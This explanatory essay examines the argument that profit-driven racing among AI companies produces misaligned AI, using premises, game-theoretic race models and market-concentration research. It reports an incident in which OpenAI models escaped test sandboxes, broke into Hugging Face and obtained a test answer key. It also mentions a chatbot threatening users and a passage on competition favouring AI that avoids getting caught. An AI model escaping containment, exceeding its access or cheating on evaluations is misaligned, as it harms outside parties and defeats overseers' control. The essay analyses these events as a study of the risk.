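# Profit-driven racing as a link between corporate power and misaligned AI

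## What is the argument that racing for profit leads to misaligned AI?

Frontier companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. Some critics ask what happens to everyone else when a handful of firms own a technology that can do much of the world's work. Others ask whether anyone, including the firms, can make such systems behave as their makers intend. A number of writers connect these concerns by arguing that commercial rivalry makes companies hurry and release systems whose behaviour they do not understand. On this view, the pursuit of profit helps to produce AI that acts against its makers' intentions.

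### The two concerns

Corporate power is a company's ability to use wealth, technology, lobbying or market position to impose its decisions on people who have no say in them. It is broader than market power, the economist's term for the position of a company that faces too little competition to keep it in check. A company competing hard for customers may have little market power and still decide how millions of people work.

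In Democracy Now!'s *How to Think About AI*, the science fiction writer and technology activist Cory Doctorow gave the example of a hospital that employs ten radiologists for a total of $3 million a year. An AI company could sell the hospital a system that occasionally asks a radiologist to take a second look at a scan, which would cost more and catch more tumours. He thinks the companies instead want to sell a system that lets the hospital dismiss nine of the ten, save $2.7 million, share the saving with the vendor and leave the last radiologist to approve the machine's reports at speed. This example doesn't require an AI system to disobey anyone. Some critics take the argument no further. The journalist Chris Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, locates the greatest risk in the "military-contracting capitalists" behind the technology, not in the technology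 itself.

The other concern is misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Developers train modern models rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and the tests they run afterwards can miss problems. In *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, the journalist Garrison Lovely recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environments, broke into the AI model and dataset platform Hugging Face, and gained access to the test's answer key. Lovely adds that it was not yet clear whether the models had cheated or had taken an instruction to demonstrate their skills further than intended. Both would count as misalignment, because OpenAI intended neither.

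Loss of control is a more serious problem, in which a misaligned system acts with serious effect and people can no longer correct or stop it. The Hugging Face break-in was not a loss of control in this sense, because people found the agents and contained them. Some accounts of lost control involve no escape. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* considers a slow handover more likely, in which people pass decisions to AI systems because it is convenient or profitable, until they cannot take those decisions back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a similar drift even where each system does what its users want. Strictly speaking, that drift involves no misalignment, so it is separate from the argument that follows.

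Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned about AI that escapes human control and about concentrated wealth and power, along with bioweapons and job losses (Fortune, 2026). Listing these risks together does not establish that one leads to another.

### The argument in five premises

Racing means developing or releasing faster than a company would choose if its rivals were not doing the same. A company that would move just as quickly with no competitor in sight is fast, but it is not racing. Safety effort is the time, staff and computing power that a company spends on testing, alignment research and safeguards instead of on capability. With these terms, the bridging argument, so called because it offers critics of corporate power and AI safety researchers a shared concern, runs as follows:

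1. Companies expect large rewards for leading the field.
2. Safety effort costs speed.
3. Rivals therefore push each other to spend less on safety than each would choose alone.
4. As a result, companies build and release systems before anyone understands whether those systems are aligned.
5. As a result, misaligned systems reach the world.

The reward in premise 1 is the contest prize, the extra gain from arriving first or leading the market. The premise depends on the size of the prize that companies and investors expect. According to *Who serves whom?*, ICWA's review of his latest book, Doctorow argues that the trillion-dollar valuations of AI companies require investors to believe that AI will transform the whole economy, and that the companies have been eager to encourage this belief. He doubts the transformation, but his account still supports the premise, because people who believe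 in an enormous prize will race for it even if it does not exist. The premise would fail if companies expected a close follower to earn about as much as the leader, for instance because customers switch easily between similar models. *Against racing to AGI* gives another reason to doubt the premise. It argues that if catastrophic risks remain even after a developer has aligned its system, the winner cannot use that system freely, and the contest is not winner-takes-all. That lowers the real prize, though not necessarily the prize executives expect.

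Premise 2 would fail if safety work paid for itself, and some of it does. Fortune reports that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win business from large companies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei acknowledges that the science of steering models can bring some commercial benefit, but predicts that the intensity of the race will make it harder and harder to work on the risk of AI acting on its own. Lockwood quotes the passage in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* and agrees that companies have little financial reason to slow down. Amodei's two claims are consistent if the premise is about additional safety work, beyond what customers reward. Customers notice when a model follows instructions, but they don't notice the extra month a company spends looking for a rare, well-hidden fault, so to them that month is only a delay. Refuting this narrower premise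 would require showing that the extra month is also profitable.

For premise 3, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a collective action problem in which a company that trims its safety work puts pressure on the others to match it, and all of them end up investing less in safety than they would prefer while their relative positions hardly change. It would count against the premise if a company released on the same dates, and spent the same share of its resources on safety, whether or not a rival was close behind. Nobody can observe the same company with its rivals removed, so the evidence for and against the premise has to be indirect, such as schedules that moved after a competitor's launch, internal messages, or the reasons employees give when they resign. Economists and game theorists have also built formal models to find out when the pressure should arise.

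Premise 4 can be challenged in two ways. The first is that alignment may be nearly solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some researchers now think the field has come most of the way, though its title contradicts them. Senior people at the companies have been less reassuring. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the same week that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

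The other objection is to the words "as a result". If alignment needed fifty more years of research at any pace, an unhurried company would face the same choice as a hurried one, between releasing a system it does not understand and not releasing it at all. Racing would explain only when the system was released. The bridging argument therefore assumes that the time lost to racing would have helped. This is arguably its most important assumption, and its proponents seldom defend it separately.

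Premise 5 is open to doubt because a system that nobody understands may still behave well, and monitoring may catch one that does not. A long record of hurried releases without serious unintended behaviour would be strong evidence against the premise. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence for it. The break-in happened during a test, so the misaligned behaviour reached outsiders who had not bought or used anything. Platformer, a technology newsletter, concluded that companies are responsible for how their models behave and that the most advanced models are not fully under their makers' control. But the incident bears only on premise 5, because it does not show that a rival's pace caused OpenAI's containment to fail.

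All five premises can hold to a greater or lesser degree, so the conclusion is only that racing is one cause of misaligned AI. The size of its effect depends on how much safety effort competition removes and how much that effort would have achieved.

### Two routes to the same argument

Lovely came to the argument from the left. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, his cover essay of 2024 for the American socialist magazine, opens with Larry Page, the Google cofounder, who has described superintelligent AI as "just the next step in evolution." The essay was aimed at socialists who had not taken the extinction debate seriously. Lovely told them that the quarrel between people who fear extinction and people who fear AI's present harms hides a deeper division, between those who want AI to be more profitable and those who want it to be more humane. He also added a link that the five premises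 leave out. People often say that one could simply unplug a dangerous system. By the time a model is powerful enough to threaten humanity, Lovely answered, it will probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and its owners will resist switching it off. Here profit obstructs the correction of a misaligned system, whatever its part in creating one. (States without a profit motive have also built dangerous technology at speed, as readers of the essay were quick to object.)

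In his 2026 book *Obsolete*, Lovely describes what the companies want to build as a machine that produces labour itself. He bases this on their own stated aims. OpenAI defines its declared goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. His post announcing the book, *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, sets out four layers of what he calls the Alignment Polycrisis. Technical alignment means getting machines to do what someone wants, and normative alignment means wanting the right things. On the economic layer, he expects unregulated competitors to do "whatever amount of alignment helps them compete best". The geopolitical layer adds the fear of foreign adversaries, which in his view drives a self-fulfilling race.

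The economic layer of Lovely's argument is a more careful version of the usual claim that racing for profit leads to misaligned AI. He predicts that companies will supply as much alignment as they can sell, rather than neglect it, and that this amount may be large but is unlikely to match what safety requires. Anthropic's success with large customers is consistent with this.

When the book came out, Lovely summarized his view in *My Book Obsolete is Available Now!* as "dystopia or doom". The result is dystopia if the machines obey their owners, who then hold vast power over everyone else, and doom if they don't obey, in which case nobody holds that power. This version treats corporate power and misalignment as alternative outcomes of one race, but Lovely also argues that corporate incentives cause misalignment.

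*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a survey by three researchers at the Center for AI Safety, gives the fullest early statement of the argument from the AI safety side. It begins with two general faults of markets. Those who benefit most from an economic activity have reason to disregard the harm it does to others, and intense competition makes companies focus on the short term. Its AI example is Microsoft's launch of an AI-powered search engine in February 2023. At the launch, chief executive Satya Nadella announced that a race had begun, and within weeks the chatbot had threatened to harm users. A Microsoft technology executive had written in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things the company could fix later.

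Hendrycks and colleagues cite three industrial disasters. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to design and manufacture the Pinto in 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing, rushing to compete with Airbus, introduced a new flight-control system on an updated aircraft without adequate testing or pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. In Bhopal, India, a Union Carbide subsidiary's pesticide plant leaked gas that killed thousands. Hendrycks and colleagues then make a selection argument. Developers who follow rigorous procedures are slower and lose ground to less scrupulous ones, so competition pushes even developers who want to be careful to move faster. The end result is that highly powerful AI is built before anyone properly understands how to make it safe.

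The disasters show that competition can have this effect, but not how often it does, because they were chosen for being disasters. Bhopal also fits the pattern poorly. By the paper's own account, the company cut maintenance and training because profits were falling, not because it was rushing to be first.

Hendrycks and colleagues also treat the AI race and "rogue AIs", which the bridging argument connects, as separate sources of catastrophic risk, alongside malicious use and organisational accidents. They class the race as a structural cause and rogue AI as an internal one with its own technical explanations, such as a system that optimises a flawed measure of success to an extreme, or one whose goals drift as its surroundings change. In its simplest form, then, the bridging argument is that racing takes away time developers might have used to find and remove a bad goal, not that racing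 creates the goal. Another chapter makes the stronger claim that competition directly selects for harmful traits. An AI system constrained to "never break the law" has fewer options than one constrained only by "don't get caught breaking the law", and if the second performs better, it may spread through the market.

By September 2026, employees of the frontier companies were making the argument themselves. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race between OpenAI and Anthropic towards systems that people may be unable to control. Hubinger publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, but added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Such statements are good evidence that insiders feel pressure to race, but weaker evidence of what anyone has cut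 because of it. In the same article, Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, warned that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. If he is right, OpenAI has used its corporate power to resist a check on misaligned systems.

### Earlier bridges between the camps

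People tried to reconcile the two groups of researchers before the race argument became as prominent as it is now. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, addressed the split between people who study immediate problems, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and people who study the risks of broadly superhuman AI. They called the apparent lack of connection a mistake, arguing that current research directions, policies and collaborations could shape what happens much later, and that people working on present problems could use forecasting from those who study long-term risks. They link the two concerns through the later effects of present work, rather than through a common cause, commercial or otherwise.

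In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compare the risks and remedies discussed in 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety. They distinguish four ways in which the ethics and safety camps deal with each other: they attack each other's legitimacy, refuse to engage, share a platform without addressing each other's arguments, or practise "critical bridging", which means mapping real disagreements and looking in good faith for work to do together. Bridging can mean connecting communities, worldviews or problems, and they argue for connecting problems.

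The overlaps they find between the two literatures are concerns about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. The bridging argument claims that what one group fears helps to produce what the other fears. Overlap alone doesn't show this, because two groups can both want transparency while believing in entirely unrelated dangers. The bridging argument is therefore a bolder proposal than theirs and easier to prove wrong.

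### A corporation as a misaligned machine

The racing argument is often discussed alongside a different but similar-sounding idea, that corporations themselves behave like misaligned AI. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) borrows the novelist Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs". He compares them to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary factory AI, which is told to make paperclips and ends up treating humanity as an obstacle. O'Reilly writes that corporations have an overriding command to increase profits and that they also resist oversight. For example, the drug company Purdue Pharma successfully lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings planned for the opioid OxyContin. Human executives and boards are supposed to restrain the corporation, but companies pay them in stock options, which gives them the same goal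 of increasing profits.

This is an analogy between a profit-seeking corporation and a misaligned AI, whereas the bridging argument is that competition between corporations leads to misaligned AI. Either can be true without the other. If corporations are as single-minded as O'Reilly describes but AI systems are easy to align, the analogy holds but premise 4 of the bridging argument is false. Alternatively, the companies might be conscientious, run by people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and competition could still push them to release systems they do not understand. Hubinger's defence of Anthropic describes something close to this second case.

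O'Reilly also claims that AI systems will inherit the objectives of the corporations that create, own and manage them. This claim doesn't depend on haste. It is a worry about corporate power rather than misalignment as defined above, because an AI system that faithfully pursued its owner's profits would be doing what its developers intended, however much harm it did.

*Against racing to AGI* lists the catastrophic misuse of aligned AI as one of several independent dangers, so solving alignment would not remove them all. Misalignment may also have causes that changing corporate incentives would not affect. Even if all five premises are true, the two concerns could overlap only where racing for profit leads to misalignment. This leaves open whether the chain makes corporate power and misaligned AI one problem or connects two problems that would each exist without the other.

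## Why would a company that fears catastrophe race anyway?

An AI catastrophe would probably ruin the company that caused it, so even a selfish company has a reason to be careful. According to premise 3, rivals push each other to cut safety effort. Formal models show how this can happen even between companies that understand the danger and would rather avoid it.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple model that later writers on AI races still use. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability, c, between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance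 of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing one.

A team that wins safely receives 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If another team wins safely, the losers receive 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much each team dislikes seeing another win. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Companies can have enmity in this sense without being hostile to each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) notes that a company may mind a rival's victory less if the advantage of being first is small. Enmity therefore rises with the contest prize.

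Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth just under s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader then succeeds with probability s. The follower stays behind as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead Δ is at least e. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula, which describes a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own.

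With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. At half that enmity, it chooses 0.6. The follower could then overtake by choosing a safety level of about 0.3, but its expected payoff would also be about 0.3, no better than the 0.3 (half of 0.6) it would get by letting the leader win. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the follower could win with a safety level of nearly 0.5, for an expected payoff of nearly 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 it would get for coming second.

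Both teams in this example want to avoid disaster, and with no rival the leader would choose complete safety. The same payoffs also weaken a common defence of racing, that a careful company must stay in front because a careless one would otherwise win. If, at full enmity, the leader committed to complete safety and the follower believed it, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.7 and would have no reason to go lower. The chance of disaster would then fall from 70% to about 30%. The leader doesn't do this because it would lose, and at full enmity losing is worth nothing to it. The defence is stronger if the rival cares less about disaster, or if several teams behind the leader are also racing one another.

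The leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, and the best two of five teams are likely to be closer together than two teams on their own, so extra teams usually increase the danger. More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities increases it too. Suppose two teams have full enmity and capability can range from 0 to 2, twice the range of safety. The paper's formulas then give no risk of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and about 42% if every team knows all of them. With five teams, the risks are 60%, 67% and 67%.

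A team that knows nothing about the state of the race gains only a slightly better chance of winning from a small cut in safety, and it bears the extra risk whenever it wins. A leader that can see a rival just behind knows it must cut safety. But extra teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and skill counts for much more than haste. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat a large field.

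The model is too simple to predict what a real company will do. Each team decides once and cannot respond to a rival, and no team can choose not to build the system. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators.

### What normally keeps products safe

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They ask why companies in other fast-moving industries don't race to the bottom on safety. Drug companies, for example, also gain from reaching the market early. The authors think the most plausible explanation is that companies in established industries suffer more of the consequences of their own failures. Customers who can recognise a safer product will pay more for it, a dangerous product damages its maker's reputation, injured people can sue, and regulators can ban products or fine companies.

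These pressures are weaker for AI. A customer can't inspect a neural network for hidden faults, and often the company can't either. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method if a failure might be irreversible. Liability works badly when the harm is spread thinly over many people, or is so large that the company could never pay for it. A company can lose at most its own value, so it has little financial reason to treat a disaster that costs a thousand times that value as worse than one that costs exactly that much. The danger that falls on others and that the company leaves out of its calculation is called a hazard externality. Regulators face the same technical uncertainty as companies, and a company can move to another country to avoid regulation. Askell and colleagues wrote when governments had passed few laws aimed at AI, so their account of regulation is the part most likely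 to be out of date.

A race makes matters worse, because being careful makes a company fall behind as well as lose money. Suppose two companies each choose between careful development and cutting corners. The invented figures below are one company's payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 5 | 1 |

Cutting corners is better for each company whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival cuts corners too. Both companies therefore cut corners and get 1, although both would have got 4 by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a competition problem that trust doesn't solve, because even a company certain of its rival's good behaviour gains by cutting corners.

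Suppose that lawsuits and lost customers reduce the payoff for cutting corners against a careful rival from 5 to 3. A careful company with a careful rival no longer has a reason to cut corners, but a company that expects its rival to cut corners will still cut corners itself. If p is the chance that the rival is careful, the expected payoff is 4p for being careful and 3p + (1 − p) for cutting corners, so being careful is better when p is above one half. This is a coordination problem, in which each company would be careful if it could count on the other to be careful.

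From the general form of this comparison, Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that favour cooperation:

- Companies trust each other more.
- They gain more when everyone is careful.
- A careful company loses less if its rival cheats.
- The cheat gains less.
- Everyone loses more when nobody is careful.

A close race makes cheating more rewarding, and a company that underestimates the danger sees less to lose.

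Askell and colleagues also give reasons for being less pessimistic. Companies interact repeatedly, so they can build trust and punish cheating in ways they couldn't in a single round. Being first may not be worth much, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit as a worst case, not because they believe it, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true.

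### Would each company stop if the other did?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country joined in. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* describes the two men as caught in a prisoner's dilemma.

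The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from the same remarks, which they read as evidence that each company would slow down, but only if its rivals did. That would make the race a coordination problem. But the remarks also fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company would also welcome a pause that bound everyone. The difference is that in a prisoner's dilemma a company would keep going even after its rival had stopped, and neither man's answer covers that case. Amodei's concern with enforcement suggests that he expects some company would keep going.

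In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies develop their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and stopping is permanent. Each company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either company continues, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which this disaster may occur, depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. Once both companies stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

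In one of their illustrations, Fudenberg and Koh assume that development raises a company's own profit at a rate of 0.5 a year and that its rival's development lowers it at a rate of 0.25. Nobody has estimated these values for real companies. With a constant hazard below 0.25 a year, both companies expect to earn more if both race than if both stop. The competition problem arises between 0.25 and 0.5, where both would gain if both stopped, but a company whose rival had stopped would still choose to continue.

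When the hazard exceeds 0.5 (roughly a 40% chance of disaster within a year), companies face a coordination problem. Each wants to stop, provided that its rival does too. If the rival carries on, the company that stops loses profit to it and remains in danger, because the hazard depends only on whichever company is ahead.

If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the coordination problem disappears. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the technology then goes no further than the point where a company would stop if it took its rival's technology as frozen at the current level. A company that stops there knows its rival will see this, face the same choice and stop too. They also prove that the technology goes at least as far as the point where a company would stop if its rival had never started.

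Competition can still push companies to advance the technology far. In one example, the hazard grows as the technology advances. If the two companies always split the market evenly, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If the leader takes a larger share, they could continue until it reaches at most 0.8, given the example's parameters.

### Slow news and low trust

Real companies can't see into each other's data centres, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that news of one company stopping reaches the other after a random delay. Until then, the company that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to disaster. If the delay is long enough, neither company wants to stop first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, although they may also have equilibria in which they stop. If the news arrives sooner, both companies eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second. The technology overshoots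 its upper limit by an amount that shrinks as the delay shortens.

A delay in noticing what a rival is doing has to be very long to cause ruin by itself. In the paper's illustration, the hazard is 1 a year, so a continuing race would last one year on average before ruin. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium only when news takes an average of 15 years to arrive. The companies value a safe future so much more than a short race that stopping is worthwhile even if the rival has only a small chance of noticing in time. Slow detection is therefore a weak explanation for racing between companies that trust each other and think the danger is this high.

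Distrust does more damage. Each company may fear that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. With the same figures and an average delay of two years, every equilibrium ends in disaster if a company thinks the chance that its rival would ever stop is below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, two companies willing to stop may do so at once or race forever. Above 17%, the probability that they race forever falls quickly as trust grows.

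These thresholds are low because the hazard is extreme. At a lower hazard of 0.6 a year, the same formulas give a threshold of about 38% instead of 9%. Companies need more trust to halt a less dangerous technology, because each has less to gain from a safe outcome and more to lose by stopping alone.

A modest improvement in monitoring can also make it harder for companies to stop. Suppose that two companies agree to stop on a certain date. If each can soon check what the other has done, each is tempted to carry on past the date and stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped. In one example, with trust of about 8%, the companies can keep such an agreement when news of a rival's actions takes more than 2.3 years on average to arrive, but not when it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years. When news arrives faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile and the companies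 can stop again. Better monitoring has this harmful effect only within a narrow range of trust.

### When can companies keep to a slower pace?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down, pause and start again. In the model, safety includes alignment research and society's readiness, and it advances by itself at a steady rate below the companies' top speed. A disaster is possible only while the most capable AI is ahead of safety, so a pause doesn't remove the danger until safety catches up. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety does.

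If the profit figures stay the same as before, safety advances at half of top speed, and the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead, the model has two thresholds. Two companies that race together grow faster than two that pace together, and the extra growth is worth half of 0.25, or 0.125 a year, to each of them. A company that races on its own account gains half of 0.5, or 0.25 a year.

Below a hazard of 0.125, the companies can't sustain permanent pacing. Between 0.125 and 0.25, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both companies prefer pacing, and because they deal with each other repeatedly, each can deter the other from racing by threatening to race in response. Above 0.25, the companies can still pace, but a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium because a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival won't.

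When the danger is low, companies race because they find the profits worth the risk. Others may still consider the risk high. A hazard of 0.12 a year falls just inside the range where only racing can be sustained, and it means a 45% chance of disaster within five years. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies count only their own lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the harm to society. Two companies in this range would turn down a joint pause even if they trusted each other completely. A company with no rival would also press ahead, so this is not racing in the strict sense.

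A company's behaviour depends on how much danger it believes there is. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and he later said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. This is what the model predicts when a company raises its estimate of the danger, though one executive's reaction to one incident is weak evidence.

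In the middle range, a small loss of profit from slowing down can be enough to keep a race going. In one example from the paper, the leader slows down, its rival never does, and the leader speeds up again once the rival has caught up. The leader earns about 1.5% less than it would have by racing throughout. A company that maximises profit won't accept that loss, but one that cared even a little about outsiders might.

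Companies also use new models internally before they release them, so a company that cheats can build a lead in secret. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in the middle range, pacing is sustainable only if this hidden period is short enough. With the profit figures above and a discount rate of 0.3 a year, their formula gives a maximum of about 12 weeks at a hazard of 0.13, 14 months at 0.15 and four and a half years at 0.2. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

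### What the results depend on

All these models assume that a disaster would ruin every company. If it ruined only the company responsible, each company would take more care with its own system, but a rival's recklessness would no longer threaten it, so the shared danger that makes a coordinated stop attractive would disappear. If the harm fell entirely on outsiders and did not affect profits, companies interested only in profit would ignore the hazard, however large. The Hugging Face break-in harmed an outside company without ending anyone's profits, so it was closer to this case than to the disaster in the models.

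The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models also know the hazard and agree about it, whereas real researchers disagree widely about the danger. A company that thinks the danger is small will keep racing at a point where a more worried rival would stop. The rival can't tell it apart from a company that would never stop, so a sincere disagreement about risk can do the same damage as distrust.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that any team can reach complete safety if it gives up enough speed. If nobody knows how to raise safety above 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and half enmity, which could otherwise go up to 0.6, is already as safe as it can be. The chance of disaster is then 50% with or without the race, and the model no longer supports the bridging argument. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that safety improves at the same rate whatever the companies do. If safety researchers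 need ever more capable models to make progress, a pause slows them too, and pacing becomes harder to sustain.

*Racing to Ruin* depends heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when development stops. If the risk persists, stopping only keeps the hazard from increasing. Suppose a company discounts the future at 5% a year, the hazard is 0.02 and rising by 0.01 a year, and further development would raise its profits by 10% a year. Under Fudenberg and Koh's revised rule, it should stop. If the hazard is already 0.2 and rising at the same rate, it should continue, because it can expect so little time before a catastrophe even if it stops. So when the risk persists, a higher level of danger prolongs the race, the reverse of the original result.

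This reversal doesn't happen in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* because safety eventually catches up during a pause, even though existing AI models stay dangerous in the meantime. But if safety is far enough behind, waiting is not worthwhile for the leader, and it never stops racing.

The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* also no longer holds if a company that has stopped can start again. The threat to resume can then keep the race going beyond the limit or persuade both companies to stop well short of it. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that the results would change again if the second company's technology added to the danger. The first company to stop would then make the race safer for its rival, which might respond by racing longer.

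## Is the race driven by competition or by the power the winner would gain?

Critics of corporate power usually say that technology companies face too little competition, but the models of racing give reason to think that AI companies face too much. If both are true, breaking up a dominant AI company would limit its power but make the technology more dangerous, while letting rivals merge would make the technology safer but give the merged company more power.

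*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes this dilemma. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that companies can adapt to many uses. Training one costs a great deal but serving another customer costs little, so Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. A monopolist can charge more, has less reason to improve its product and has more to gain from lobbying its regulators. If many industries depend on the same model, a single fault in it could disrupt much of the economy at once. But competition could lead developers to skimp on safety research, and Vipra and Korinek thought a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be better than "breakneck competition".

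Vipra and Korinek didn't conclude that monopoly is safe. A dominant company would have less need to hurry, but its profits would let it buy more computing power and hire more of the few people who can build these models, so it might reach dangerous capabilities sooner than a larger number of poorer rivals would. Vipra and Korinek didn't estimate which effect is larger.

### Competing for a market

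The two complaints concern different kinds of competition. Bakeries on the same street compete within a market. Each wins customers from the others, and none expects to be the only baker left. Companies bidding to run a city's only railway compete for a market, because the winner will have the passengers to itself. Vipra and Korinek suggested that because AI models might play a part in nearly all production, the companies that make them may, in the extreme case, "compete for the entire economy".

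Companies can compete intensely for a market because the winner expects to face little competition afterward. They have little market power yet, but the winner would gain enough to bring corporate power with it, and this expected power is a large part of the prize. Critics of corporate power and the race models can therefore both be right about the same industry, since the critics object to the position the winner would hold and the models describe what companies will risk to get it.

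Early pricing fits this account. Vipra and Korinek noted that in 2023 several companies were giving away access to their chatbots, apparently to win market share before their competitors. Selling below cost makes sense for a company that expects to recover the money once it dominates the market, though Vipra and Korinek also noted that such a strategy is hard to prove.

The prize is worth racing for only if an early lead lasts. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why it might. Users' questions and corrections provide data for improving a model, and the better model attracts more users. A company with the best model can use it to help build the next one. Customers who switch AI assistants lose what the old one had learned about their habits. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that these effects vary between applications, and that the data advantage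 may be weak where extra data soon stops helping.

Even a modest lead can cause a premature release. Suppose two companies each have a system with a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns 1 in each of two periods if its maker has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its maker 4.2 and then leaves the market. A company that releases now loses an average of 0.04 in the first period (0.8 minus 0.84), whereas testing for one period would reveal for certain whether its system is safe. If the companies always split the market equally, both wait.

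Now suppose a company that releases first keeps 60% of the later market instead of half. The extra 10% matters only if both systems turn out to be safe, because a company whose rival has failed gets the whole market anyway. With independent risks, both systems are safe 64% of the time, so the lead is worth 0.064, more than the expected loss of 0.04. Both companies therefore release immediately, so neither gains a lead and they share the loss. If the two systems have the same faults, as they might if they use similar methods, both are safe 80% of the time and the lead is worth 0.08. Choi and colleagues find more generally that similarity between systems makes this kind of race to the bottom more likely.

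No company has yet permanently won the market for foundation models. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) discusses the risk that the market will tip towards one company, and how concentration could turn into an "unprecedented accumulation of power". The version published in 2025 also describes fierce competition among the leading companies. An OECD policy brief finds that the market has been dynamic over the past three years, but that structural risks to competition remain. This record suggests that future dominance is not certain, although companies' belief in it is enough to start a race.

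Competition within a market can instead improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models competition among companies that build products on another company's AI model and bear some of the costs when that model is unsafe. It finds that this competition generally raises investment in safety, but the paper leaves out catastrophic risk.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

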